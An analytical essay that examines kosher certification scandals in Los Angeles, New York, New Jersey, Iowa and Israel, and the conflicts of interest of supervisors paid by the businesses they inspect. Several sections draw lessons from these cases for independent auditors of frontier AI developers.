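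Doheny's prices may have been a better clue. Agaki said in the Los Angeles Times article *Private investigator denies setting up owner of kosher meat market* that a local rabbi approached him because people were complaining that Doheny sold meat "way too cheap." A supervisor watching deliveries might not notice low prices, but a competitor who buys from the same slaughterhouses would. A competitor may also complain because he is losing customers, and some of Engelman's supporters suspected that rival distributors had set him up. Agaki denied that anyone had hired or paid him. He said he had worked about 150 hours on the case, which would have cost $18,750 at his usual rate of $125 an hour.

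### A ruling in time for Passover

On Sunday, March 24, RCC officials and other local rabbis watched the video and called Engelman in. He denied wrongdoing, then admitted that he had brought unauthorized products into the shop two or three times. The RCC withdrew its certification that day.

Nobody established what was in the boxes. Engelman told the meeting that they held poultry and that he had never sold anything non-kosher. According to other reports, he said the meat was kosher but not glatt, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it was poultry, since the lung test applies to cattle, not chickens. Agaki suspected that it was ordinary non-kosher meat. He said he had obtained about 5,000 counterfeits of a glatt producer's labels, and the plates for printing them, from a relative of Engelman's.

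Families all over the city had already bought their holiday meat. The RCC consulted Rabbi Yisroel Belsky, an authority on Jewish law who advised the OU, and he ruled that people could eat anything they had bought from Doheny before three o'clock that afternoon. He relied on the principle of the majority (*rov*). If most of the meat in a shop is known to be kosher, a customer may presume that any given piece is kosher. JTA's *The great unanswered question in the Doheny meat scandal* (2013) compares this to the rule for milk, which isn't kosher if it comes from a terminally ill cow. Because most cows are healthy, people may drink milk without checking which cow it came from. The principle doesn't allow anyone to mix in non-kosher meat on purpose.

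Rabbi Meyer May, the RCC's president, told JTA that the ruling would have been the same if the smuggled meat had been completely non-kosher. The RCC therefore didn't ask Engelman for evidence of where it came from, and May said he had no legal power to make him explain. That may have been enough to decide whether people could eat the meat, but an auditor would also want to know how much was smuggled in and for how long. Those answers also matter to the ruling, because it assumed that most of the stock was kosher. The RCC based that assumption on the amount of properly labeled meat in the shop, while it was still investigating whether Doheny had counterfeit labels.

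### What it cost the shop and the agency

By Thursday Doheny was open again with a new certificate in the window, valid until April 1. The Weisses had returned, promising two supervisors at all times and seven cameras that the father could watch from home. On March 31 Engelman sold the business to Shlomo Rechnitz, a local businessman, who transferred the deal a week later to David Kagan, the owner of a competing kosher retailer. The shop was still closed in late May, mainly because of a dispute over who would certify it. Rechnitz had told May that the shop would reopen under the RCC, but Kagan's existing business used Kehilla Kosher, the RCC's main local rival.

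According to JTA, Engelman had also allegedly brought non-kosher meat into another shop in the area in 1983. May said he would never have agreed to certify Doheny if he had known. He suggested that agencies might keep a list of serial offenders, which the industry lacked.

Three businesses had publicly left the RCC by late May, the largest a bakery with six locations. Their departures give a rough idea of what exposure costs an agency. If exposure would destroy an agency with a hundred equal clients, its threshold for honesty is 1 percent. The RCC survived, and if it lost the fees of four such clients, counting Doheny, its threshold would be 25 percent. This estimate is crude, since Doheny was unusually large and other clients were thinking of leaving, and it doesn't show that the RCC looked away on purpose. But the financial penalty for missing a fraud was probably much smaller than the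 loss of the whole business.

The RCC brought in the OU to review its work. Rabbi Moshe Elefant, who helped run the OU's kosher division, told the Jewish Journal in June that the two agencies were competitors "to a degree" and that the OU had so far declined the RCC's offers of payment. His colleague Luban endorsed the supervision at three restaurants after visiting them. The RCC's own chief rabbinic authority wrote that the OU's auditor had found good staff and generally high standards but a need to "improve and upgrade in many areas." May had promised in April to publish the audit results, but by late May he declined to discuss them.

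More specific changes emerged the following winter. The Yeshiva World's *RCC’s ‘Unparalleled Review and Transparency’ Leads to New Era of Kashrus Standards* lists precise written instructions for the supervisor at each business, continuing training, and more inspections, with different inspectors covering the same shops. The OU told some of its own local supervisors to keep inspecting RCC businesses and file reports. Five rabbis with no ties to the RCC also began regular inspections as volunteers, according to the St. Louis Jewish Light's *Volunteer kashrut oversight board formed in L.A. in wake of scandal* (2014). These outside visits are the most valuable change because they let people who don't depend on the shop's fee check the RCC's supervision, though it is unclear whether volunteers would keep inspecting for ten years.

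My Jewish Learning's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food Certification* presents the aftermath as evidence that the system corrects itself. Kehilla won some of the RCC's clients, and the OU helped a competitor because a scandal at one agency hurts them all. The argument seems right about how the system recovers from a scandal but is less convincing about how it detects fraud. A rival butcher had reported the fake labels three years earlier, and it took an unpaid investigator with a camera to get the RCC to act.

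### Who should pay the supervisor?

Decades earlier, Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, one of the most influential American authorities on Jewish law in the twentieth century, had ruled that a supervisor should receive his pay only from the certification agency and should have no direct financial dealings with the business he supervises. Rabbi Yair Hoffman, who cites the ruling in a 2022 column, argues that American agencies routinely violate it.

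The agencies accept the principle. Luban endorsed it in a paper for a rabbinic study day at OU headquarters on May 1, 2007, but he made an exception on insurance grounds for supervisors stationed at one business. Those supervisors most need the protection, because a full-time supervisor in a butcher shop could lose his whole income over one complaint, while an inspector who visits forty factories would lose little.

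Hoffman doubts the insurance explanation and says he knows at least a dozen brokers who would cover an agency's whole staff. He suspects the real difficulty is that an agency would have to meet its payroll even when restaurants paid late, which it could solve by making them pay in advance. That sounds workable, but cost is a constraint in this business. The owner of one Orange County delicatessen told the Los Angeles Times in the 1990s that he couldn't afford certification, and Elefant warned in 2013 that stricter oversight might force some Los Angeles restaurants to close.

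Hoffman asks readers to imagine a city that saves money by letting restaurants hire their own health inspectors, which would inflate their ratings. An auditor he knows was horrified to hear a supervisor call the store owner, rather than the agency, his boss. Hoffman also objects to secrecy. He says an agency that finds non-kosher food in a restaurant may impose a fine of tens of thousands of dollars without telling the public or the other agencies, so nobody else learns from the mistake.

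He makes three proposals:

- Every agency would pay 5 percent of its certification income to an independent body that supervises the agencies.
- Roving inspectors, perhaps with funding from wealthy donors, would check the work of on-site supervisors, such as whether they had inspected the salad for insects.
- A professional employer organization, a company that handles payroll and personnel for other businesses, would take over the agencies' supervisors, and their pay would rise.

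The third most directly answers Feinstein's concern, because the supervisor would no longer get his wages from the shop. It would not reduce the agency's own interest in keeping the account. The 5 percent surcharge targets that interest, and it could work if agencies had to pay regardless of what the independent body found. If they could stop paying after a bad report, the independent body would have the same conflict of interest as the agencies.

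Roving inspectors already exist on a small scale. Rabbi Sholem Fishbane of the Chicago Rabbinical Council told Yochonon Donn (2022), in a *Mishpacha* magazine interview, that his agency employs a rabbi who only rechecks produce that restaurant supervisors have already checked. No client pays for him, so the agency has to fund him another way.

No agency seems to have answered Hoffman directly. Agencies have mostly responded to the scandals by tightening controls. After the 2022 scandal in Manalapan, New Jersey, Fishbane, who also heads the agencies' trade association, said members were considering nine changes. Those he described involved distributors, ordering, deliveries, cameras and some kind of auditing system. None of these concerned who pays the supervisor, an arrangement that Israel's High Court ordered ended in Israel.

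### Monsey and Manalapan

Hoffman treats Doheny as one of a series, along with a butcher in Monsey, New York, and the restaurant in Manalapan. The Monsey case became public in early September 2006. Moshe Finkel, a Hasidic butcher who owned Shevach Meats, sold non-kosher chicken under kosher labels in space he rented in a kosher supermarket. The New York Times reported that the labels came from two plants that had stopped supplying him because he hadn't paid them. The supermarket's owner became suspicious and called in local rabbis. They broke into the cooler and found chickens with the kidneys still inside, an obvious sign the meat wasn't kosher, according to a manager quoted in The Forward's *Pot Bust, Meat Scam Hit Kosher Companies*. Rabbi Shlomo Breslauer, who supervised Shevach, then withdrew his approval. Kosher News' *Rabbis and Community Look for Elusive Answers* (2006) reports that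 rabbis responded by proposing that such shops have permanent supervisors and that agencies hold the keys and alarm codes, so Shevach probably had neither safeguard.

OK Kosher (2022), which certified Kosher Chinese Express in Manalapan, said on September 8 that it had assigned several full-time supervisors to the restaurant and that only they had keys. When somebody sent the agency a video of the owner buying non-kosher chicken and meat in bulk, it closed the restaurant, concluded that those products hadn't gone inside, and let it reopen. A few days later, its rabbis found empty boxes from another non-kosher brand in a shared dumpster. The owner then admitted that he had been bringing in small amounts of non-kosher meat since a chicken shortage that March. OK Kosher found no physical proof, but thought he had sneaked the meat in during working hours. Rabbi Yudel Shein, who had supervised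 the restaurant 18 years earlier and passed on the video, said in The Forward's *Following scandal, kosher Chinese restaurants in Brooklyn move to distance themselves* that he had long worried about the owner having a key. Another supervisor had heard that the Manalapan supervisor didn't have a key.

In all three cases the first warning came from outside the agency. The RCC and OK Kosher each investigated a warning and cleared the business before the fraud came out. They may have investigated honestly and found nothing, but an agency that has approved a business has a reason to hope its approval was right.

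### Bribed, absent or fooled

When people say that a supervisor "failed," they may mean that he went easy on the owner because the owner paid him, that he wasn't there or didn't know what to look for, or that a dishonest owner deceived him. These failures need different remedies. Moving the supervisor to the agency's payroll helps with the first, but it won't keep him in the building or teach him to recognize a counterfeit label.

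Engelman waited for the supervisor to leave before unloading, which is the best evidence that pay hadn't bought the supervisor's silence. An owner with a cooperative supervisor could have unloaded in front of him. The evidence suggests that the supervisor broke a rule by leaving and that Engelman used his absence to deceive him. The RCC called the supervisor "otherwise dedicated" and said it had suspended him, although its administrator told Hurwitz that the supervisor hadn't been punished and was suffering from guilt. Pay could still have had a less direct effect, because a supervisor who sees the owner every day, and perhaps depends on him for wages, may find it easier to trust him for half an hour, but nothing in the case tests this.

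The evidence suggests that Shevach's owner, Finkel, deceived a supervisor who was mostly absent. Rabbis and customers trusted Finkel because of who he was. He would also have met the standard that some rabbis proposed after the Manalapan case, where the owner wasn't Jewish. They argued that agencies should certify only observant owners, who would lose their standing in the community if caught.

The cause of the Manalapan fraud is harder to identify because the key is in dispute. If OK Kosher is right, the owner got meat past supervisors who were on duty, which suggests deception and probably some inattention. If Shein's worry was justified, the owner could have come in when nobody was watching. Neither version suggests that a supervisor took money or kept quiet. OK Kosher's *Kosher Spirit Chanukah 5783* (2022) states that the agency's current practice is to interview, hire and train restaurant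 supervisors itself. If it did so at Manalapan, the supervisors there were already fairly independent of the owner, and the fraud still went on for about six months.

So none of the three cases is good evidence for Hoffman's main complaint, though he may still be right about the incentive. A supervisor who goes easy on his employer leaves little trace, while a video or a dumpster full of boxes makes a scandal easier to expose. Supervisors have also caught owners. In 1990 the RCC dropped another Los Angeles meat company after a supervisor found a non-kosher supplier's box in its dumpster. *Passover Kosher Meat Scandal in Los Angeles Latest in String of Mishaps*, in The Forward, recounts a story from the president of Star-K about a caterer who tried to serve non-kosher turkey. The rabbi on duty knew that local kosher butchers didn't slaughter turkeys that big, and when he asked for the invoice,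 the supplier's name had been torn off. He caught the caterer because he knew the trade, which is an argument for training supervisors better and probably for paying them more.

OK Kosher's restaurant rules show how an agency can guard against supervisors being absent. Supervisors check in and out by GPS, sign every invoice, and seal raw meat with signed tape after it leaves its original packaging. The restaurant must give the agency access to its cameras, and missing footage prompts an investigation. But if a supervisor checked in at seven and slipped out to pray at five past, a GPS log of arrivals and departures might not show the absence. The cameras would record it, but someone would need a reason to check the footage.

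Visits from headquarters could also catch him. The two rabbis who run the department say they visit each restaurant several times a week. They oversee nearly a hundred restaurants, including some in California that a colleague handles. Even if the two rabbis had only fifty to visit, going to each twice a week would mean about eight visits a day for each rabbi, six days a week, and they also answer the phone. It would be surprising if every restaurant got that many visits.

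### An auditor inside an AI company

Suppose an outside auditor works full-time at a frontier AI developer to confirm that nobody trains or uses a powerful new model before it has passed the tests in the company's safety framework. Feinstein's rule is a sensible place to start. The auditing organization should hire her, pay her and decide when to move her, and the developer should pay the organization in advance. She shouldn't also consult for the developer, for the same reason that a kosher supervisor shouldn't wait tables at the restaurant he supervises. This costs little and removes one temptation, but the kosher cases suggest it won't be enough.

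She should also be able to inspect any site, internal model or computing record without notice, including at night. Engelman's boxes came from a warehouse that no supervisor covered, and an auditor based at headquarters could similarly miss a training run in a rented data center. She could compare the computing power the company bought with the amount its declared projects used. If the supplier's bills show 100 units and the declared projects account for 80, somebody has to explain the other 20. The bills should come straight from the supplier so that the developer can't edit them.

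Someone other than the developer has to notice when the auditor is away. Doheny's locks were excellent, but they stayed open after the only man with a key had left. An AI company could avoid this by making the auditor's permission to start a large training run or release a model expire when she goes off duty, with a relief auditor available so that work can continue. The auditor's own organization should see the sign-in records, and a second auditor should visit at irregular times. If an employee or a competitor reports a problem, someone who has never approved the company should investigate it.

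## Iowa: Agriprocessors and its certifiers

Unlike the Doheny case, the Agriprocessors case raised few doubts about whether the meat was kosher. The company, which ran a slaughterhouse in Postville, Iowa, still went bankrupt, and its manager went to prison. Its certifiers had inspected the slaughter and left the treatment of workers to the government. The company was also so large that dropping it would have left much of the country short of kosher meat.

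Rabbi Seth Mandel, the Orthodox Union's head of kosher slaughter, estimated in The Forward's *Raid on Kosher Slaughterhouse Sparks Fears of Meat Shortage* that Agriprocessors produced about 55 percent of the glatt beef sold in the United States, 85 percent of it in Postville. By that estimate, one plant supplied nearly half of the country's glatt beef. Genack, the head of the OU's kosher division, told JTA that the company had about 60 percent of the whole kosher meat market. It was usually the only supplier in areas with few kosher consumers.

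The OU and Rabbi Menachem Weissmandl both approved the meat in 2008. Weissmandl led a small community in Monsey, New York, and was also head rabbi at the plant. A third certifier, the Manhattan congregation K'hal Adath Jeshurun (KAJ), had quit about a year earlier. Its president said in The Forward's *Kashrut Certifiers Fight Over Slaughterhouse Turf* that Weissmandl had put a new chief supervisor on his own payroll and restricted KAJ's access to the slaughter. Weissmandl replied that the certifiers had hired the man jointly and that KAJ wanted a second boss in the plant. The dispute matters for the OU too, because the OU often delegated oversight of the slaughter to the chief supervisor.

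Weissmandl said in The Jewish Star's *No walkout at Rubashkin, says Rabbi Weissmandl* that the slaughterers and supervisors were technically his employees, but that the money came from Agriprocessors. He wouldn't say who signed the paychecks. Formally, this arrangement is close to Feinstein's rule that supervisors should get their pay from the certifier. But one morning after the raid, some of these employees interrupted production to ask a member of the Rubashkin family, which owned the plant, to make up for income they had lost when the plant cut its working week. Feinstein wanted to prevent this kind of dealing between supervisor and owner.

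### The 2004 video

In the summer of 2004 an undercover worker from the animal rights group PETA filmed cattle at the plant. Right after the ritual cut, workers tore out the animals' windpipes and gullets, and some steers limped for more than a minute. OU officials at first defended what the video showed as consistent with Jewish law. Within days, according to The Forward's *O.U. Reverses Stance on Slaughterhouse*, the OU's executive vice president called the tearing "especially inhumane." Genack visited and found the plant's kosher practice in good order. The OU still had the plant stop tearing out windpipes and allowed workers to stun animals that kept moving.

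Rabbi Harry Cohen, a supervisor at a Brooklyn meat distributor, thought the meat wasn't kosher. He told JTA that the tearing would have damaged the lungs, so nobody could have examined them properly for disqualifying defects. This is the most serious criticism of the certifiers' kosher work at Postville, but the OU's rabbis rejected it.

The government's inspectors also did badly, even though the plant had no control over their salaries. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found that they had done nothing to stop the inhumane slaughter, had accepted gifts of meat from plant employees, and had played computer games in their offices. The department disciplined three of the ten inspectors.

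### The raid and the Orthodox Union's threat

On May 12, 2008, federal immigration agents arrested 389 of the plant's 968 workers. The OU wanted the founder, Aaron Rubashkin, to appoint a new chief executive in place of his son Sholom. Genack said in *OU pushed for Sholom Rubashkin ouster* (Fertig, 2008) that the OU would withdraw if there were "criminal culpability." After the founder promised to replace his son, Genack softened his position, saying in The Forward's *Kosher Industry Lacks Contingency Plan* that the OU would not be compelled to drop the plant even after an indictment. The company hired a former U.S. attorney as compliance officer but did not appoint an outside chief executive that summer.

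On September 9 Iowa's attorney general charged the company, both Rubashkins and three personnel employees with 9,311 child labor violations involving 32 minors, seven of them under 16. JTA's *O.U. may revoke kosher stamp for Agri as criminal charges filed* reported that within hours Genack announced the OU would suspend its supervision in "a week or two" unless new management was in place. He said the charges were enough, without a conviction. But the family could keep the plant and help run it under an independent chief executive, and Genack was prepared to be flexible about the date. The High Holidays, when demand for kosher meat rises, were about three weeks away.

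Nine days later the company appointed Bernard Feldman, a Long Island lawyer, as CEO. The Orthodox Union's *Statement Of The OU On New Agriprocessors CEO* (2008) welcomed him as "an independent professional." The Forward's *Averting Kosher Crisis, Meat Giant Hires Long-time Attorney to be New CEO* pointed out that he had previously served as the company's counsel. The threat had worked much faster than four months of requests, but the OU applied a loose standard of independence.

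In late October Iowa fined the company nearly $10 million over unpaid wages, and federal authorities arrested Sholom Rubashkin. Agriprocessors filed for bankruptcy on November 4, according to JTA's *Agriprocessors files for bankruptcy protection* (2008). The company later pleaded guilty to amended child labor charges, and the state dropped its charges against Aaron Rubashkin, the Iowa newspaper The Gazette reported. In June 2010 a jury acquitted Sholom of all 67 child labor counts he still faced, according to Radio Iowa's *Jury acquits Rubashkin on 67 child labor violations* (2010).

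By then a federal jury had convicted him of 86 financial crimes. In *United States of America vs. Sholom Rubashkin* (2011), the opinion upholding the verdict, Judge Murphy described how employees wrote false invoices so the company could borrow more, and how money went through a kosher grocery store and a religious school to disguise its source. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sholom Rubashkin sentenced to 27 years in federal prison* (2010) put the lenders' losses at over $26 million. President Trump commuted the sentence in 2017, after Rubashkin had served more than eight years.

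### What the certificate covered

Weissmandl refused to join the OU's threat. He told JTA, "My business is kashrut," and said he would keep certifying the plant as long as its kosher standards stayed high. Genack defended a narrow certificate more fully in *Yated Interview with Rabbi Menachem Genack, CEO and Rabbinic Administrator, OU Kosher* (Hisiger, 2008). He said that government agencies had the authority and expertise to enforce labor, safety and environmental law, and that the OU did not. He added that the plant's twenty federal inspectors hadn't noticed some of the alleged violations either.

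A rabbi who can judge a cow's lungs may be no better than anyone else at spotting a forged identity card. About 25 Jewish leaders, some from the OU, once toured the plant by prior arrangement. The correspondent of Hamodia, an Orthodox newspaper, came away convinced that the plant was on a "sure legal, moral, and ethical footing." An announced tour by people who don't know what to look for is probably worse than no inspection, because it gives false reassurance.

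Genack's point about the federal inspectors is weaker. They were there to inspect meat, so their silence about the workers' ages proves little. Even on hygiene, the inspectors and the rabbis could get in each other's way. In February 2004 a federal inspector saw rabbis handling soiled turkeys without washing their hands between birds, and ordered a halt. Someone overruled him and told him that he "could not interfere with the rabbis," according to JTA's account of the inspector general's report. (He told them to wash anyway, and they did.)

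The OU went beyond kosher matters. It asked for a compliance officer and a new chief executive, and urged the owners to talk to a union. Genack justified this by saying the scandal was damaging the reputation of kosher food and of Orthodox Jews. In effect, the OU left the investigation of labor abuses to the authorities and used its symbol as leverage once they had acted. This division of work is sensible but slow, since the Forward had reported on conditions at the plant in 2006, two years before the raid.

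Rabbi Morris Allen, who led a Minneapolis congregation in Judaism's non-Orthodox Conservative movement, thought the division was wrong in principle. He told Severson, in *Kosher Ethics*, that the biblical law against abusing a poor laborer is as important as the laws about food, and that a religious community shouldn't leave its own duties to the government. He proposed a second seal, Hekhsher Tzedek, for kosher food whose producers also met standards for corporate conduct and the treatment of workers and animals. Genack objected that such standards would be arbitrary. One would have required wages above the industry average, which he said would make half the companies in the country unethical by definition.

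The Conservative movement's synagogue organization adopted the seal, and the Reform movement's rabbinical body endorsed it. Its backers later renamed it Magen Tzedek, but it doesn't seem to have appeared on any product in shops, probably because demand was weak. Lubinsky, who spoke for Agriprocessors, said that Orthodox Jews were the basic customers for kosher food and didn't want anyone to redefine it, and shoppers had largely ignored calls to boycott the company. A more modest seal from the group Uri L'Tzedek is free for restaurants and covers the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and safe conditions. It largely avoids Genack's objection, because most of those standards are already law.

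An AI audit can be misunderstood in the same way as a kosher symbol. If an auditor confirms that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, the public may take this to mean that the developer is safe. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope and level of assurance in a standard form. They also want audits to cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Different specialists could divide that work, as the rabbis and federal inspectors did at Postville, but someone should also publish a list of what nobody has checked.

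### Did the fees matter?

No public evidence shows that fees made the certifiers more lenient. The OU's income from the plant doesn't appear to be public, and no witness or document in the court cases and news reports says that money influenced a kosher ruling. KAJ withdrew its certification over access, although Agriprocessors suggested that it had ended the arrangement itself.

There is good evidence that the plant's importance to the food supply made the OU more cautious. Genack said so repeatedly. He told Fertig that prices would rise significantly without the company's products, and he told JTA that a withdrawal would cause "a tremendous disruption." Lubinsky went further, saying in The Forward that the OU "can't drop them," though as the company's consultant he had an interest in saying so. Other producers increased their output after the bankruptcy, but in Meat+Poultry's *Filling the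 kosher void* Genack still called the closure a big loss.

The OU could probably have afforded to lose the fees. It supervised about 8,000 plants, according to Yated Ne'eman's *Spreading the Light of Kashrus Throughout the World*, an interview from around 2010. Even if Postville had paid a hundred times as much as the average plant, it would have provided only about 1.2 percent of the income. Weissmandl was more exposed, because the plant's money paid a large staff that was nominally his. He refused to threaten withdrawal, as one would expect of a certifier who depended on a client, but also of one who sincerely believed that his job was limited to kosher law.

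### One client in five

Suppose exposure would put an auditor out of business. By the earlier calculation, honesty then pays only if the chance of exposure is greater than the client's share of the auditor's income, which is 1/*n* if the auditor has *n* equal clients. If the auditor would lose only half its business, the chance must be more than twice that share.

| Equal clients | Threshold if exposure costs everything | Threshold if exposure costs half |
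|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

A large kosher agency is near the top of this table, and an auditor that works only for the few frontier AI developers is near the bottom. If one developer provides half of the auditor's income, the threshold for that developer is 50 percent, however many others the auditor works for. Sharing each audit among several firms doesn't help, because if every firm audits the same five developers, each developer still provides a fifth of every firm's income.

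One remedy is to cap the share of an auditor's revenue that may come from a single client. The European Union's 2014 audit regulation has a milder rule for auditors of companies such as banks and listed firms. If one client provides more than 15 percent of an auditor's fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. An auditor whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal fees would get 20 percent of its fees from each, which is above that threshold.

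Under a strict cap of 10 percent, an auditor that earned $2 million from each of five developers would need another $10 million from elsewhere. It might test AI products for hospitals and banks, or do security work for ordinary companies.

Work for hospitals and banks lowers the threshold only if a scandal would cost the auditor that business too. If the auditor would lose all $20 million, the threshold for each developer is 2 divided by 20, or 10 percent. If the hospitals and banks would stay, only $10 million is at risk, and the threshold goes back to 20 percent. The best outside customers are therefore those who would leave an auditor they couldn't trust. Outside income also makes a refusal easier to survive, which is why Star-K wants an agency to be able to lose a major account without cutting staff.

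Because the field is so new, the people who are best at auditing frontier developers may do little else, and a strict 10 percent cap could shut them out or push them into work they aren't good at. It would be more sensible to start with the mandatory disclosure of financial relationships that Brundage and colleagues recommend, and tighten the limit as the market grows. The audit firm should also promise its staff other assignments, because an auditor who has spent three years at one developer may depend on that account for her job, even if it provides only 2 percent of the firm's revenue.

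The OU's problem at Postville was that the public depended on the product, which neither a cap nor other work would have solved. An AI auditor could face the same problem if it wanted to withdraw approval from a model that hospitals and banks relied on. The contract should therefore include penalties short of a shutdown, such as blocking the developer's next release while the current model keeps running under closer monitoring. It should also specify in advance what triggers each penalty and when. Genack had to decide this under pressure as the holidays approached, and his conditions changed between May and September.

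## Israel: supervisors paid by the businesses they inspect

Israeli restaurants don't have to be kosher, but the law requires those that call themselves kosher to have a certificate from an official rabbi. This gives Israeli certifiers more power than the Orthodox Union had over Agriprocessors, where it could only threaten to withdraw its symbol. The old European community council had a similar legal monopoly, but it employed its own slaughterers, while most Israeli supervisors work for the businesses they inspect. The High Court ordered an end to this arrangement in 2017, but businesses were still paying most of the supervisors' wages in mid-2026.

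### Assigned by the council, employed by the business

The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Government's Kashrut Law* (2026) describes how kosher certification has traditionally worked in Israel. Under a 1983 law, a business could get its certificate only from the rabbi of its own locality, the council of the Chief Rabbinate (the state's central rabbinic authority), or a rabbi the council had authorized. Private agencies could add their own approval but could not replace the official certificate. Each local rabbi set his own requirements, so two branches of the same chain might have to follow different rules.

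The local rabbi usually works through a religious council, a public body that runs religious services in the area. The council assigns a supervisor to the business, which then employs him. Feinstein's ruling on payment was meant to prevent this arrangement, although the owner doesn't choose the supervisor.

The institute counts about 16,400 certified businesses and 6,000 supervisors, some of them part-time. The supervisors provide more than 8 million hours of supervision a year at a cost of around 500 million shekels.

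| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | NIS 500 million ÷ 8 million hours | about NIS 62 |
| Hours per business | 8 million ÷ 16,400 | about 490 a year, or 9 a week |
| Cost per business | NIS 500 million ÷ 16,400 | about NIS 30,500 a year |
| Hours per supervisor | 8 million ÷ 6,000 | about 1,330 a year |
| Businesses per supervisor | 16,400 ÷ 6,000 | about 2.7 |

These are rough averages, and a large hotel presumably needs far more than nine hours a week. The number of supervisors is also an estimate. The institute's *Opinion on the Prohibition of Fraud in Kashrut Law* (2026), written for members of parliament, extrapolates the number from about 4,200 in 2017 and notes that the Ministry of Religious Services doesn't seem to have exact figures.

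The last row shows how exposed a supervisor is. If he has 2.7 equal employers and loses one of them for being strict, he loses 37 percent of his income. Suppose that getting caught in a false approval would cost him all his posts. By the earlier calculation, honesty then pays only if the chance of getting caught is greater than 37 percent. For a supervisor who works full-time at one hotel, the threshold is 100 percent. (It would be lower if the religious council promptly found strict supervisors another post.)

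### Twenty-seven hours in a day

The State Comptroller, who audits the Israeli government, opened an annual report in 2017 with kosher supervision. According to Israel National News, the report found that 95 percent of supervisors were paid by the businesses they supervised, which the comptroller called a conflict of interest. The institute's opinion gives a range of 81 to 95 percent, based on one sample by the comptroller and one by the ministry. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it was a large majority in both samples.

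The comptroller also found that businesses had illegally paid supervisors in cash, without the required taxes, pension contributions or vacation pay. This may make the conflict of interest worse, because a supervisor who takes untaxed cash shares a secret with the owner and may hesitate to report him for anything else.

Some supervisors recorded up to 16 hours of work a day. One was reportedly paid for 27 hours in a day, according to The Times of Israel's *Comptroller slams corrupt kosher supervision process*. Three restaurants could, for example, each have paid him for nine hours. An owner who pays an absent supervisor still gets the certificate, though nobody watches his kitchen. If a quarter of the 8 million hours were fictitious, each hour of actual supervision would cost about NIS 83 rather than NIS 62.

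Other findings had little to do with who paid the supervisors. The comptroller reported widespread nepotism and the use of unauthorized supervisors. According to the institute, state and local auditors had found over the years that religious councils monitored their supervisors loosely, and that supervisors were often absent during required hours. The auditors also found that some rabbis and council heads had used their certification powers for personal or political ends. Several auditors even questioned whether the food was kosher. The religious councils were already responsible for the supervisors' work, so putting supervisors on the councils' payroll wouldn't by itself make anyone check their attendance.

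### An order without a deadline that mattered

In 2017 the High Court ruled that a business could no longer pay its supervisor's wages. The Movement for Fairness in Government had brought the petition, which dates to 2004, judging by its case number.

Little had changed by August 2018, when Attorney General Avichai Mandelblit wrote to the prime minister, the chief rabbis and the responsible ministers. According to Israel Hayom's *AG warns rabbinate could lose monopoly on kashrut certification* (2018), he warned that further delay would make a review of the 1983 law's constitutionality more likely. A court might then find the law's restrictions on private certificates unenforceable. He urged them to cut the tie between businesses and their supervisors by the High Holidays, which were a month away.

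The threat was well chosen because the Rabbinate cared about its monopoly. But after the holidays, the businesses were still paying their supervisors, and the Rabbinate still had its monopoly.

The government had alternatives. In Petach Tikvah, a city east of Tel Aviv, a local supervisory body had employed the inspectors in a pilot program. Israel Hayom called the pilot successful, though it gave no results. Officials were also considering a national body, possibly a nonprofit, that would collect money from businesses and pay the supervisors. The Chief Rabbinate preferred to have the religious councils employ them and opposed using manpower companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chief Rabbinate partly backs kashrut reforms ahead of High Court deadline*. Such companies are close to what Hoffman later proposed for American supervisors. Under all of these plans, owners would no longer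 have paid supervisors directly, but there was disagreement about who should control the supervisors instead.

### The reform of 2021

Matan Kahana, the minister of religious services two governments later, tried to solve the problem through competition. His reform, passed in November 2021, would let licensed private agencies issue kosher certificates in place of the local rabbi, and let local rabbis compete for business outside their own areas. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agencies would employ the supervisors. Private agencies could also certify imports, which the Chief Rabbinate had controlled.

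A certifier would have to follow a published standard. The Chief Rabbinate's council could write one, and so could any committee of three current or former local rabbis that included at least one current or former city rabbi. The Chief Rabbinate would license and supervise the certifiers.

This last provision was the reform's weak point, since it required the Chief Rabbinate to license competitors to its own system. The chief rabbis had opposed the law and did not cooperate. The reform was due to take full effect in January 2023. A few days earlier, after an election had changed the government, Likud and the strictly Orthodox party Shas signed a coalition agreement in which they promised to repeal it.

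Repeal took another three and a half years, during which the reform was law but was hardly carried out. The 2021 act let the minister extend the old arrangements in places that weren't ready, six months at a time for up to five years, and successive orders did so. The institute stresses that this power let local rabbis keep issuing certificates but didn't let anyone suspend the rest of the reform. The Chief Rabbinate still had to set up a licensing office, and it never did.

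The ministry said it made no sense to spend money on a new system that parliament was about to abolish. That might have justified a delay of a few months, but the government didn't present a draft of the repeal until November 2025, almost three years after the reform should have taken full effect. During the transition, some local rabbis were able to certify businesses outside their areas, but the private agencies gained no new authority.

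### Tzohar's two weeks

Tzohar, an organization of Orthodox rabbis who try to bring religious and secular Israelis closer together, had started its own supervision service in 2018. It could not use the word "kosher" on its certificates, so it certified restaurants as "supervised." A separate High Court decision in 2017 had made this possible by allowing businesses without official certification to state truthfully what standards they kept and who checked them. Tzohar keeps its inspectors financially and professionally separate from the businesses they inspect, according to Israel Hayom's *Tzohar secures historic kosher certification rights from Chief Rabbinate*.

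Tzohar applied for a license under the 2021 law, got no decision, and went to court in 2023. In November 2025 Justice Alex Stein ordered the Chief Rabbinate to decide whether Tzohar qualified and, if it did, to issue the license, Israel National News reported. Stein wrote that after many extensions and postponements, the state's only answer was that the law was going to change, and that this was no answer. The Rabbinate still didn't decide, and Tzohar petitioned again in March 2026.

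On July 1, 2026, the Chief Rabbinate's director-general, Yehuda Cohen, signed the license. The Rabbinate's own council and the Ministry of Religious Services disputed it within hours. The ministry's director-general called it unlawful, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council disputes Tzohar kashrut certification approval*.

The legal argument was about procedure. The council had 30 days to object on kosher grounds. The state's lawyers argued that this period began only with a formal referral, which Cohen had never made, so Tzohar could not rely on the license (The Jerusalem Post, *State submits position on Tzohar kashrut-license dispute*). Cohen replied that the council had been a party to the court case for years without ever raising such an objection. Tzohar added that it had already issued certificates and that revoking the license could hurt hundreds of businesses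 (The Jerusalem Post, *Tzohar urges High Court to uphold kashrut license*).

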